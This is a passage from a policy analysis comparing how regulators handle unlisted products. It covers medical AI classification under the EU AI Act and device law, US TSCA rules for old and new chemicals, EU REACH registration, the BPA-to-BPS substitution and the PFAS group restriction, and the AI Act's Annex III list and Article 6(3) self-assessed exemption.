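Laboratory tests that no rule names are in class B by default. This includes AI software that interprets an ordinary vitamin test, so a notified body must assess it and it is high-risk under the AI Act. Other medical software that no rule names is in class I and is not high-risk. Legislators adopted both defaults in 2017, seven years before they passed the AI Act.

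Borrowing device law's classes is reasonable because they already sort products by danger, and a second sorting would give makers more paperwork and perhaps conflicting results. But a device class mainly reflects the risk of injury or illness. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems also address bias, unpredictable behaviour and lack of transparency, as its 2026 amendment explains. For example, a class I app that works badly for women with irregular cycles could escape these requirements even though its makers never had to show that it treats users fairly.

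That amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), kept both conditions of Article 6(1) but narrowed them slightly. AI that only helps with convenience, efficiency or quality control, and does not affect safety, no longer counts as a safety component. AI does count if its failure would endanger health and safety. A scheduling assistant inside a hospital scanner would probably no longer fall under Article 6(1), but the mole app still would, because it is itself the device.

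Outside review also no longer makes a system high-risk if the only reason for the review is a risk unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. Without this change, a class I wristband could have become high-risk because of its wireless connection. The amendment makes clear that including AI in a product doesn't by itself oblige the maker to use a notified body. Medical AI that falls into class I by default therefore still isn't high-risk.

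The duties for devices that remain high-risk now start on 2 August 2028. A system already on the market by then is exempt until its maker significantly changes the design, and the exemption also covers new units of the same model. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must also adopt delegated acts that relax particular AI Act duties where product law already provides equal or better protection. These acts may not lower the overall level of protection.

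### The proposal to loosen the rules

The European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro* (2025), issued in December, would revise both regulations, which the device industry had complained about for years. MedTech Europe's *Revision proposal is first step towards fixing Europe’s complex Medical Devices* (2025) says structural deficiencies in the regulations have caused certification bottlenecks and left patients unable to get some products. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Neufassung der EU-Medizinprodukteverordnung* (2026) reports criticism that recertification costs have driven highly specialised devices off the market, including some that no other supplier can replace.

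The proposal would rewrite Rule 11. A Commission official told RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, that the aim was to match the class of software more closely to its clinical risk and avoid classing it too high. A&O Shearman expects that significantly more software could fall into class I. An app that moved from class IIa to class I would no longer need a notified body, and under the AI Act as it stands, any AI in the app would no longer be high-risk through Article 6(1).

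A separate part of the proposal would affect medical AI in every class by moving both regulations from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Even an app in class III would keep the high-risk label, but most of the Act's duties would no longer apply to it directly and would have to come from device law instead. Medical Device Network calls the change a fundamental shift, though it describes it as removing devices from the Act's high-risk scope.

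Regulation 2026/1744 has already moved machinery out of Section A, but it left medical devices and laboratory tests there. It handled the machinery change carefully, requiring the Commission to write matching AI requirements into machinery law and apply them by 2 August 2028 to avoid a gap in the rules.

The proposal is not yet law. The European Parliament's health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026, and interest groups reacted the same day. Pharma Deutschland's *MDR-Reform* welcomed improvements to the classification rules and to the link with the AI Act, and estimated possible savings of €3.3 billion a year. The German inspection companies' association, TÜV-Verband, warned that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Both groups have money at stake, since drug makers sell products that need review and some inspection companies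 earn fees as notified bodies. Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on a text. In July, Oliver Schenk, the member of parliament in charge of the file, expected those talks to begin at the end of 2026 or in early 2027, according to Deutsches Ärzteblatt.

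## How US chemical law treats old chemicals and new uses

The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA) set no date for reviewing old chemicals, whereas the EU gave makers of old laboratory tests a few extra years before outside review. Under TSCA, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) evaluates industrial chemicals from manufacture to disposal and regulates those that pose "unreasonable risks" (Yen and Bowers, 2021, *Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)*). Pesticides, drugs, cosmetics and food additives fall under other laws.

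The EPA compiled the TSCA inventory, a list of chemicals in commerce. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, about 62,000 chemicals were already in commerce when the EPA began reviewing new ones in 1979. They went onto the inventory without a safety review. Listing exempts a chemical's makers from notifying the EPA before they produce it, whereas being on the FDA's list of device types brings duties. In 2006 GAO counted more than 82,000 chemicals on the inventory, so grandfathered ones still made up about three quarters of it.

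The maker of a chemical that is not on the inventory must send the EPA a premanufacture notice at least 90 days before production. Under the original Act, the maker did not have to test the chemical first and could start production if the EPA took no action in time. According to the EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA* page, before 2016 the agency made a risk finding on only about 20% of new chemicals. It dropped the other 80% from review and let them go to market.

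Old chemicals were harder for the EPA to control. It could restrict one only by writing a rule and defending the evidence in court. According to GAO's *Chemical Regulation*, the EPA had to demonstrate certain risks before it could demand data from companies, but it often needed the data to demonstrate those risks. By 2005 the EPA had required testing for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 old chemicals.

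### Why the asbestos ban failed

Asbestos looked like the easiest old chemical to ban, because there was such strong evidence that its dust causes cancer and lung disease. The EPA started work in 1979, and a panel reviewed more than a hundred studies. In 1986 the EPA concluded that exposure posed an unreasonable risk, and in 1989 it banned almost all asbestos products in three stages. Manufacturers sued, and a federal appeals court overturned most of the ban.

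In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit noted that Congress had required "substantial evidence" for TSCA rules. The judges considered this more demanding than the usual test, under which a court strikes down only arbitrary rules. They presumed the ban valid but, citing the Supreme Court's benzene ruling against OSHA, still expected the EPA to justify its view that the products posed an unreasonable risk "no matter how regulated".

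The Act also required the EPA to use the "least burdensome" requirements that would give adequate protection, with options ranging from labels to a total ban. The judges concluded that the EPA had to start with the mildest option, work out its costs and benefits, and move to a harsher one only after showing that the milder one would not give adequate protection. The EPA had instead compared eliminating asbestos with adding no new regulation. Because it believed that no level of exposure was safe, it had not calculated how many lives labels or stricter workplace rules would save.

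The EPA had also declined to assess the likely substitutes for asbestos, some of which cause cancer. For products with no substitute, it offered temporary waivers. The court objected that a firm would have to prove it deserved a waiver, when the Act required the EPA to prove that a ban was necessary.

The EPA expected the whole ban to save 148 or 202 lives, depending on whether it discounted future benefits, at a cost of $450–800 million, or roughly $2–5 million a life. But the ban on asbestos pipe alone would save about three lives at $43–76 million each, and the judges had good reason to question it. The judges' point about substitutes is also strong, and resembles Huber's example of the plastic bottle and the exploding glass one. The weakest part of the EPA's case was that it counted only lives saved over the next thirteen years, although asbestos can take decades to cause disease. The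 court acknowledged that the true benefits were therefore unknown, which counted against the ban because the EPA bore the burden of proof.

The court let the EPA keep its ban on some products that were already out of production and on uses that nobody had yet started. Rothschild (2024) writes that TSCA was long considered a dead letter after this judgment. Before 2016 the EPA restricted only five old chemicals or groups of chemicals, including asbestos and PCBs, and Congress had ordered the restrictions on PCBs. GAO's *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1994) gives a total of nine, probably because it includes new chemicals. It attributes the small number to high legal standards, but also to the EPA's preference for using other environmental laws.

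### What Congress changed in 2016

In 2016 Congress amended TSCA through the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act. Under the old law, a new chemical could go on the market if the EPA missed its review deadline. The EPA must now make an affirmative finding on every new chemical, and the maker has to wait for that finding even if the deadline passes. The EPA says this change increased its workload about fivefold.

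The EPA's figures for new chemicals and new uses run from June 2016 to 1 April 2025.

| Outcome | Notices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed without restrictions | 777 | 34% |
| Allowed with restrictions | 1,001 | 44% |
| Prohibited, or not allowed before further testing | 23 | 1% |
| Withdrawn | 466 | 21% |

The EPA rarely refuses a chemical or use outright. It mainly uses review to attach conditions, and how often it does so changes with policy. In fiscal 2019 the EPA allowed 267 chemicals or uses without restrictions and 79 with them, compared with 40 and 132 in fiscal 2024.

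The EPA now has to prioritize old chemicals and evaluate, without considering cost, whether each high-priority one poses an unreasonable risk. If it finds such a risk, it has a year to propose a rule and two years to finish it. Congress removed the requirement that the EPA choose the "least burdensome" rule and let the agency order tests without first demonstrating a risk, but kept the substantial evidence standard.

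The EPA has missed many of the new deadlines. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) lists fourteen chemicals for which the agency still had to propose rules in mid-2026. One is a group of flame retardants that the agency finished evaluating in September 2020. A court-approved agreement required the EPA to complete eleven risk evaluations during 2026, and it had completed one by the end of June.

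Courts have also held the EPA to its standard of evidence, both when it restricts a chemical and when it leaves exposures unregulated. In 2020 the EPA evaluated 53 uses of methylene chloride, a solvent, and found that 47 posed an unreasonable health risk (Bergeson, 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review*). On 15 September 2026 the Fifth Circuit threw out both the resulting 2024 rule and the risk finding behind it. *The East Fork Decision* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that the judges found the risk assessment unsupported by substantial evidence and inconsistent with the best available science. In May 2026 the Ninth Circuit sent back a rule on the flame retardant decaBDE because the EPA lacked substantial evidence for leaving some routes of exposure unregulated.

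### How a significant new use rule works

TSCA also lets the EPA issue a significant new use rule, or SNUR, which names a chemical and defines which of its uses count as new. A SNUR is easier to defend in court because firms may go on selling the chemical for its other uses. A firm that wants to make, import or process the chemical for a significant new use must notify the EPA at least 90 days in advance. Since 2016, the firm has also had to wait for the EPA's finding, as it would with a new chemical.

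Before it writes a SNUR, the EPA considers how much of the chemical firms would produce and how the use would change people's exposure. It does not have to prove that the use is dangerous. A SNUR therefore shifts the burden to the firm for future uses. The Fifth Circuit had not let the EPA use waivers to shift that burden for existing uses.

Most SNURs follow the review of a new chemical. Suppose an EPA order lets a firm make a new coating ingredient on condition that nobody sprays it. The order binds only that firm. Once production starts, the ingredient joins the inventory, and a competitor could then make it for spraying without telling the EPA. A SNUR prevents this by defining spraying as a significant new use for every firm, much as the FDA's special controls bind later makers of the same type of device after a De Novo grant. The EPA must start work on such a rule, or decide against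 one, within 90 days of its order. Beveridge & Diamond counted 64 final SNURs and 56 more proposed in the first half of 2026.

### The 2019 asbestos rule

In April 2019 the EPA issued a significant new use rule (SNUR) for an old chemical, asbestos. The surviving part of the EPA's 1989 ban covered uses that had not begun by then, but not most of the uses that existed in 1989 and later stopped. Before the rule, a firm could have brought back asbestos floor tiles, for example, without notifying the EPA.

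The rule names discontinued uses such as cement products, roofing felt, vinyl floor tiles and missile liners. It also covers any other use that is neither ongoing nor already prohibited under TSCA. It does not cover ongoing uses, such as the asbestos filters that some plants use to make chlorine. SNURs usually exempt finished articles, but this one also covers asbestos in imported goods.

The rule changed the default for unlisted uses of asbestos from lenient to strict. Before it, an importer could have started selling asbestos roofing felt immediately, and the EPA would have needed a full risk rule to stop the sales. Now the importer must first file a notice describing the use, the expected volume and the likely exposure. The EPA can allow the felt, attach conditions or prohibit it, and no felt may enter the country for sale until the agency decides.

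A SNUR is weaker than a ban, and critics complained that this one created a path to approval for products that the EPA should simply have banned. Without it, however, the EPA would have had no notice of these uses. In March 2024, 45 years after it began work on asbestos, the EPA banned the ongoing uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American firms still imported. Industry groups called the ban too strict, while a union and health groups called it too weak. On 19 November 2026, in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, the Fifth Circuit dismissed all the challenges because no challenger had established a right to sue, so the ban stands without a ruling on its merits.

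### When a use changes after sale

A SNUR can cover only new uses. The EPA normally sets the cutoff at the date it proposes the rule, so that companies cannot escape the rule by starting a use before it becomes final. But the agency may not know about every existing use. In 2020 it issued a SNUR for certain PFAS, a family of very persistent chemicals. It later learned that Inhance Technologies, which treats plastic containers with fluorine to stop leaks, was creating some of these PFAS as a by-product. In December 2023 the EPA issued orders prohibiting this as a significant new use, but the Fifth Circuit vacated them in March 2024 because Inhance had been treating containers this way since 1983. The EPA would have to use the slower process for old chemicals to restrict this overlooked use.

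Even so, buyers may later find uses that the maker never stated, and SNURs address this problem, which classification by intended purpose handles badly. A solvent that is fairly safe inside a sealed machine can be dangerous in a spray can. Under the EPA's general rules for SNURs, a supplier must normally make sure its customers know about the restriction. If it learns that a customer has begun a significant new use without notifying the EPA, it generally has to stop supplying that customer. The AI Act's exemption for systems already on the market lasts until their design changes significantly, whereas a new use can trigger a SNUR even if the product hasn't changed.

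It is hard to tell how well firms comply. The EPA received only 100 significant new use notices between June 2016 and April 2025, compared with 2,385 premanufacture notices. Firms may be avoiding the restricted uses, or some may be starting them without notice. In June 2026 the EPA announced a $450 million settlement with the chemical company Chemours over PFAS pollution, subject to court approval. The EPA's complaint included allegations of missing or inadequate notices for new chemicals and new uses.

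### Delay, innovation and review before sale

The chemical industry complains mainly that review takes too long. According to the American Chemistry Council's *The TSCA Backlog* (2026), the EPA was reviewing 453 new chemicals on 28 May 2026. Of these, 416 had passed the 90-day deadline and 307 had waited more than a year. The council, a trade association, argues that firms commit hundreds of millions of dollars to plants that then stand idle, and that unpredictable reviews push research and production abroad. It is particularly concerned about materials for semiconductors and batteries.

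Firms file fewer premanufacture notices than they used to. The EPA received 416 in fiscal 2017 and 167 in fiscal 2024. The sharpest fall, from 371 to 178, came in fiscal 2019, when the EPA raised its standard fee from $2,500 to $16,000, so review delays may explain only part of the decline. Firms also cause some of the delay. In April 2025, 136 of the 427 notices under review were waiting for the firm to send information or sign an order.

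Bergeson & Campbell, a law firm, reports that the EPA completed 135 reviews in fiscal 2025, down from 165 the year before. The firm finds it promising that the 18 decisions on notices received during fiscal 2025 took less than six months on average. However, that average excludes slower cases from the same year, which were still pending.

A firm that makes no more than 10,000 kg of a new chemical a year can apply for an exemption with a quicker, 30-day review. Between June 2016 and April 2025, the EPA granted 1,966 applications for this and similar exemptions and denied 358. The exemption is a sensible way to reduce the burden of a strict default, because the volume cap limits exposure while officials still know little about the chemical.

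The best argument for review before sale is the EPA's record with old chemicals. Before production begins, a condition such as a ban on spraying costs little, because no customers depend on the chemical yet. Once they do, the EPA must prove its case against firms with a great deal to lose, while exposure continues. In the earlier calculation, the backlog of new chemicals supports the industry's case by raising C, the cost of controlling a safe product, while the slow control of old chemicals supports the case for review by raising L, the loss from leaving a dangerous one uncontrolled. Faster reviews would reduce C without giving up the protection.

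In early 2026, Republicans on House and Senate committees circulated drafts that would renew the EPA's power to charge fees and revise other parts of TSCA. Democrats responded coolly to both. In August, more than 30 scientists and health advocates urged the Senate not to weaken the law (SEJ, *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk*, 2026). The same month, two campaign groups sued over the EPA's approval of two new chemicals for making semiconductors (Bergeson, *NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals*, 2026). A separate Senate bill, the Sound Science Act of 2026, would add to the EPA's work in each risk evaluation and expand court review.

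Congress extended the EPA's authority to collect TSCA fees, and President Trump signed the extension on 2 September, four weeks before the authority would have expired (Bergeson, 2026, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*). But the EPA's budget request for fiscal 2027 would cut about 61 full-time TSCA posts, which would probably delay decisions on both new and old chemicals.

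## How EU chemical law registers all substances and lists some

The EU requires safety data for both old and new chemicals, whereas the US added most old ones to its inventory without a review. The EU's main chemicals law, Regulation 1907/2006, is known as REACH (registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals) and is the closest real example of universal registration. A company that makes or imports one tonne or more of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), or it may not sell it. Officials call this rule "no data, no market". Companies already selling a substance when the law began had until 2010, 2013 or 2018 to register it, depending mainly on tonnage.

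Registration does not restrict a substance. If ECHA raises no objection within three weeks, the company can go ahead. Companies have registered more than 22,000 substances, while the lists that add further duties have only a few hundred entries in total. Most registered substances are therefore on none of these lists, but officials know who makes them and roughly how much.

### How data duties rise with tonnage

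The data a company must provide depend on how much of the substance it makes or imports, because tonnage is easy to measure and roughly indicates exposure. Each tonnage level includes the duties of the levels below it.

| Tonnes a year | Main data added at this level |
|---|---|
| 1 or more | Physical properties, skin and eye irritation, a gene mutation test in bacteria, toxicity to water fleas and algae |
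| 10 or more | A 28-day toxicity study, screening for effects on reproduction, short-term toxicity to fish, a chemical safety assessment |
| 100 or more | A 90-day toxicity study, effects on unborn young, long-term toxicity to aquatic life |
| 1,000 or more | Fuller studies of reproduction, and a cancer study if other results suggest a risk |

At the two upper levels, the company proposes the new tests and waits for ECHA's approval, which helps avoid needless experiments on animals. At the lowest level, below 10 tonnes, a company need only report physical properties such as melting point and flammability for an old substance that shows no warning signs.

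The thresholds apply to each company separately. If twenty importers each bring in 0.9 tonnes of the same substance, 18 tonnes reach the market and nobody has to register it. Tonnage also doesn't measure potency, so officials may know least about a substance that is dangerous in very small amounts.

### What registration misses

Polymers, which include most plastics, are exempt from registration. Legislators assumed that most polymer molecules would be too big to enter living cells, and there are far too many polymers to register each one. A polymer's maker or importer must normally make sure that someone has registered the small molecules that form it. Foods and medicines are also exempt because other laws cover them. Importers of finished goods generally don't have to register the chemicals inside unless the goods are meant to release them.

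Many of the files that companies submit are poor. ECHA initially checks only whether a file is complete, and REACH expressly excludes data quality from that check. In 2018, a German government review found that about a third of the files for chemicals at 1,000 tonnes or more did not meet the data requirements. The EU later raised the minimum share of files that ECHA examines in depth from 5% to 20%.

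The EU's auditors found an even larger gap for PFAS, the persistent chemicals in the Inhance case. The European Court of Auditors (2026), in *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS ("Ewigkeitschemikalien")*, concluded that EU law had not produced enough information to assess the hazards of most PFAS. For these chemicals, the "no data, no market" rule had largely not been applied in practice. The exemptions probably explain part of this, since many PFAS are polymers and others arrive inside imported goods or in amounts below one tonne.

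### The lists on top

REACH has three lists for substances that need more than registration. The candidate list contains substances of very high concern, such as those that cause cancer, damage fertility, disrupt hormones, or persist and build up in living things. It had 251 entries in November 2025, some covering whole groups of substances. If a product contains more than 0.1% of a listed substance by weight, its supplier must tell business customers and any consumer who asks.

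The Commission can move substances from the candidate list to the authorisation list, which has 59 entries. After a set date, companies may use such a substance only if the Commission has authorised that use. The applicant must show either that it adequately controls the risk, or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. Authorisation doesn't cover imported finished goods, so a factory outside the EU can still use the substance and export the product to Europe.

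A restriction can ban or limit a substance in any product, including imports. The restriction list has more than 70 entries, many of which cover only particular uses. The burden of proof is on officials, who must show an unacceptable risk. ECHA or a member state prepares the case, and two ECHA committees examine it. After the case is published, the risk committee has nine months to give its opinion and the socio-economic committee has twelve. The Commission then has three months to draft the restriction, and member states vote on it. According to the Court of Auditors, restricting a PFAS takes five years on average.

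### From bisphenol A to bisphenol S

Manufacturers use bisphenol A (BPA) to make hard plastics and can linings, and they also used it in thermal paper for till receipts. BPA mimics the hormone oestrogen, and cashiers can absorb it through their skin. France proposed a restriction in 2014, mainly to protect cashiers' unborn children. The Commission adopted it in December 2016 and gave manufacturers until January 2020 to bring BPA below 0.02% of the paper's weight.

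Many paper makers switched to bisphenol S (BPS), which the restriction didn't cover. BPA and BPS both have two phenol rings, joined by a carbon bridge in BPA and a sulphur bridge in BPS. The rings let both chemicals develop the dye, but they also help them fit the body's oestrogen receptors, so there was reason to suspect BPS as well.

ECHA's risk committee had already warned that BPS might be similarly toxic to BPA, and the 2016 regulation called for ECHA to monitor the switch. But the restriction covered only BPA, and the amount of BPS paper sold in the EU roughly doubled between 2018 and 2019. Switzerland restricted both chemicals in thermal paper in 2020.

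In 2015, Rochester and Bolden reviewed 32 studies of BPS and bisphenol F, another relative of BPA. In tests of oestrogen activity, BPS was on average about a third as potent as BPA, and bisphenol F was about as potent as BPA. Most of the studies used cells, so they are better evidence of how the chemicals act than of how much illness the chemicals cause. The EU later classified BPS as toxic to reproduction and added it to the candidate list in January 2023, three years after the BPA limit for receipts took effect. The listing requires suppliers to give information but does not ban BPS from receipts.

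Regulators call this pattern regrettable substitution: companies replace a listed chemical with an unlisted one that turns out to be about as harmful. It affects the earlier calculation of when a strict default is worthwhile, because the share of dangerous products, p, is probably much higher among close relatives of a listed chemical than among unlisted chemicals in general. A strict default could therefore make sense for close relatives even if a lenient one suits other unlisted chemicals.

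EU officials have tried to regulate bisphenols as a group. In 2022 ECHA and national authorities examined 148 of them and recommended restricting more than 30. That October Germany proposed restricting BPA and several related bisphenols, but it withdrew the proposal in 2023 to revise it. EEB, a campaign group that wants faster bans, reports in *Europe’s bold chemical safety drive is on ice* that bisphenols were among the groups the Commission had pledged in its roadmap to effectively ban. It also reports that nearly two thirds of the roadmap's 22 files were effectively frozen.

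Food law has gone further. A regulation that took effect in January 2025 bans BPA in materials that touch food, with transition periods. It also bans other bisphenols that the EU has classified as hazardous, unless the Commission authorises them. The second ban covers BPS but not bisphenols that the EU hasn't yet classified, so a manufacturer could still switch to one of those.

### Defining PFAS by their structure

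As happened with BPA, manufacturers have often replaced a banned PFAS with another that is still legal. In January 2023, authorities in Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden and Norway therefore proposed to restrict almost the whole family. This approach, called group listing, defines a family by a shared feature instead of naming each member. Some drug laws also define banned families by structure. In their summary of the revised case, *What you need to know about the updated PFAS restriction dossier* (2025), the five authorities argue that a group restriction prevents regrettable substitution. They rejected authorisation partly because it focuses on single substances.

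The proposal covers any substance containing at least one fully fluorinated methyl (CF3) or methylene (CF2) carbon atom with no hydrogen, chlorine, bromine or iodine attached to it. The refrigerant R-134a, long used in car air conditioning, has the formula CF3–CH2F and is covered because of its CF3 group. R-32, a refrigerant used in home air conditioners, has the formula CH2F2 and is not covered because its only carbon atom has hydrogen attached.

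A chemist can apply this test to a molecule that nobody has made yet. A new PFAS would therefore be restricted from the start, whereas BPS was controlled only after years of study. The five authorities put the family at more than 10,000 substances, and CMS's *Support for EU-wide PFAS restriction with targeted derogations* (2026) puts it at around 14,000. Companies make and use just over 1,400 of them, according to the Court of Auditors. Listing the rest costs industry little today and rules out thousands of possible substitutes.

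The authorities excluded a few subgroups that they expected to break down completely. Substances that break down into another PFAS are still covered. For example, ECHA explains that FK-5-1-12 is covered even though it degrades in the environment, because it forms trifluoroacetic acid, which is itself a very persistent PFAS. Both committees later opposed the exclusion. According to White & Case's *Europe’s PFAS restriction proposal is moving forward* (2026), the risk committee found too little evidence that the excluded subgroups were fully degradable.

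The restriction's structural definition of PFAS is precise, but inspectors also need a way to detect that structure in products. National Law Review's *RAC and Draft SEAC Opinions Support REACH PFAS Restriction with Targeted Derogations* (2026) sets out three limits: 25 parts per billion for any single PFAS, excluding polymers; 250 parts per billion for the sum of the measured PFAS; and 50 parts per million for all PFAS, including polymers. The risk committee noted that laboratories may not yet be able to measure some PFAS at 25 parts per billion.

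### Exemptions by use

The five authorities compared a full ban after 18 months with a ban that exempts uses for which no substitute will be ready in time. Most exemptions would last 6.5 or 13.5 years after the restriction enters into force. Without action, the authorities expected emissions of about 4.7 million tonnes over thirty years. They estimated that a full ban would cut these by about 96% and a ban with exemptions by 83%, a difference of roughly 600,000 tonnes. They still preferred the ban with exemptions because a full ban would cost much more.

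ECHA's committees disagreed about this choice because one assessed risk and the other weighed costs against benefits. In its March 2026 opinion, the risk committee considered a near-total ban the most effective way to reduce the risk. The only exemptions for particular uses that it supported were for certain protective equipment, where a ban could endanger workers. In its draft opinion from the same month, the socio-economic committee favoured exemptions wherever the costs of a ban outweigh its benefits.

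In its draft opinion, the socio-economic committee accepted the two exemption periods for practical reasons but considered their lengths rather arbitrary. It also opposed a proposed exemption without a time limit for PFAS used as active ingredients in medicines, pesticides and biocides, because the authorities had not assessed the effects of banning them.

Officials who list substances as a group don't have to examine thousands of them individually, but they must examine the uses instead. The original proposal assessed manufacturing and 14 sectors in detail. After companies and others sent more than 5,600 comments, the authorities added eight sectors, including seals, machinery, printing and military uses, and significantly raised their estimates of the tonnage used in most sectors. The threat of a ban therefore produced information that years of compulsory registration had not, which supports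 the earlier argument for strict defaults.

The committees did not examine the eight added sectors in detail. ECHA said that doing so would have delayed their opinions well beyond 2026. In its draft, the socio-economic committee recommended exempting every use in these sectors until someone evaluates them. One of the eight, "broader industrial uses", is a catch-all for uses such as industrial solvents and catalysts. An unreported industrial use could therefore fall into that sector and stay legal for a time, while an unreported use in cosmetics would become illegal after 18 months.

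The German industry federation BDI (2026) published a legal opinion arguing that the committees broke REACH's procedure by refusing to assess the added sectors. The complaint has some merit, since companies in these sectors did not get the same detailed review as those in other sectors. But the temporary exemption would protect them from an immediate ban, and waiting for a complete assessment would have delayed controls on uses the committees had already studied.

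### Whether the group includes harmless chemicals

Industry's main objection to the group is that its members behave very differently. Fluoropolymers, such as the coating on non-stick pans, are large, stable molecules. Even the risk committee acknowledged only limited evidence that they move through the environment, build up in living things or have toxic effects. It also accepted that fluorinated gases generally have low toxicity and that some warm the climate less than others. EFCTC, which represents the fluorocarbon industry, warned of unintended consequences for uses of these gases. Banning a harmless chemical would deprive society of a useful product and might, as Huber warned, lead to a worse replacement.

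The five authorities reply that the shared danger is persistence. Carbon-fluorine bonds are so strong that PFAS, or the PFAS they break down into, can last for decades or centuries. Concentrations keep rising as long as emissions continue, and removing the chemicals from soil and water is extremely difficult. If scientists discover in twenty years that one of them is harmful, a ban will come too late to undo the exposure. *Forever chemicals to cost Europe half a trillion euros by 2050* (Weizman, 2026) reports a Commission study that put the cost of PFAS pollution to Europe at €440 billion or more by 2050.

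In their reply on fluoropolymers, the committees considered the material's whole life. A non-stick pan may be fairly safe to use, but making its coating can release smaller and more mobile PFAS, and so can the waste. Wear and disposal may also produce tiny plastic particles. Fluoropolymers account for a large share of PFAS by volume, since polymers made up between 84,000 and 199,000 of the 190,000 to 340,000 tonnes of PFAS that entered the European market in 2020.

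The authorities' case is weaker where they treat the lack of a hazard classification as a gap in the data rather than a sign of safety. That is reasonable for a PFAS closely related to a known poison, but it could also lead to a ban on harmless PFAS that nobody has tested. Persistence is a better argument because it applies to almost the whole group and makes mistakes hard to reverse. Even so, the case for banning finished fluoropolymers depends heavily on emissions from factories and waste, which companies may be able to reduce. The authorities partly accept this, since they would let PFAS production for exempted uses continue under emission limits, but the risk committee could not work out suitable limits from the information it had.

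### Position in late 2026

The socio-economic committee adopted its final opinion on 19 November 2026. According to Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction*, this ended a formal process that had begun almost five and a half years earlier. ECOticias' *La Agencia Europea de Sustancias y Mezclas Químicas (ECHA) respalda la restricción* (2026) reports that the final opinion still supports a ban with justified exemptions, and that ECHA will send both opinions to the Commission by the end of the year. The Commission must then propose a restriction for member states to vote on. Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected date for the legislation. On that schedule, the general ban would start in the second half of 2028, and the longest standard exemption would last until about 2040.

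Narrower laws already cover some PFAS. *EU packaging regulation enters into force* (Houba, 2026) reports that limits on PFAS in food packaging took effect in August. The EU has also added one subgroup, long-chain acids with 9 to 21 carbon atoms, to its list of persistent organic pollutants, according to Générations Futures' *PFAS* (2026). Some governments have decided to act before the wider restriction. In July, Euronews' *Sweden to ban cancer-causing ‘forever chemicals’ sooner than EU* (2026) reported that Sweden plans to ban PFAS in everyday products.

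The Court of Auditors found that no new EU procedure to restrict PFAS had begun since the five countries made their proposal. A series of smaller restrictions might have controlled some uses sooner, although manufacturers could then have switched to other PFAS. Enforcement is also patchy. A third of member states told the auditors that they had carried out no targeted checks on PFAS under chemicals law between 2020 and 2025.

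## How the EU AI Act treats unlisted uses

The AI Act doesn't require providers to register unlisted AI systems or tell any authority that they exist, so officials learn about these systems mainly from complaints, consultations and news reports. REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, leaves most chemicals off its lists, but officials have a file on each registered one.

### Eight areas and a closed list of uses

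Article 6(1) classifies AI in medical devices and other regulated products as high-risk. Article 6(2) does the same for a stand-alone system, such as software that screens job applicants, if its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III. The annex covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes.

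Annex III covers an AI system in one of its eight areas only if one of its 25 entries describes the system's particular use. The European Commission treats these entries as an exhaustive list in its draft guidelines and expects most AI systems in the eight areas to fall outside it.

Small differences can decide whether a use is listed. Software that scores a person's creditworthiness is high-risk, but software that scores companies is not, even if it also assesses an owner who is personally backing the company's loan. When an accounting firm uses AI to meet its legal duty to detect money laundering, this is not law enforcement under the draft guidelines, since the firm isn't acting on behalf of the police. Having a person check the results does not keep a use off the list, because human oversight is one of the duties for high-risk systems.

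The European Commission's guidelines on classifying high-risk AI systems were due on 2 February 2026, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, but the Commission published only a draft, on 19 May. Its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page invited comments until 23 July. In *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, Secure Privacy expects the final version by the end of the year. Even that version won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act.

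### The exemption that providers apply themselves

A system with a listed use can still fall outside the high-risk class. Article 6(3) exempts systems that do minor tasks and don't materially influence a decision. A system needs to meet only one of four conditions to qualify. The draft guidelines illustrate these conditions with examples.

| Condition | Would qualify | Would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
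| Narrow procedural task | Filing visa documents into fixed folders | Marking the documents as useful or less useful |
| Improving finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a finished decision | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Spotting anomalies in a teacher's grading | Replacing grades without proper human review |
| Preparatory task | Giving an official the relevant legal provisions | Recommending how to decide the case |

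The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate things such as their performance, reliability or behaviour. This can exclude systems that otherwise seem to qualify. For example, an AI system that checks whether hiring decisions follow company policy remains high-risk if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, because that is profiling. The same could apply to a tool that checks a teacher's grading if it also assesses the teacher.

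No authority has to approve the exemption, but the provider must document its assessment before selling the system, show it to authorities on request and register the system in an EU database. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the amendment that also narrowed Article 6(1), shortened the database entry so that providers no longer have to summarize their reasons or list the countries where they sell the system. An outsider can still see which condition a provider relied on, but not why the provider thinks it applies.

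### Three education products

Suppose a company sells three AI products for education. The first ranks university applicants. Admission is a listed use, and a ranking clearly influences who gets in, so the product is high-risk.

The second system sorts the same applications by the course level each person applied for. Although it is used in admissions, this sorting is a narrow procedural task, so the company can claim the exemption. The company would lose the exemption if it added a feature that labelled some applications as promising.

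The third system teaches mathematics to adults who study on their own, and chooses each lesson based on their earlier answers. It probably gathers more information about its users than the sorting tool does, but Annex III doesn't list independent study.

| Product | Status | Registration | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks applicants | High-risk | Yes | Risk management, data quality, records, human oversight |
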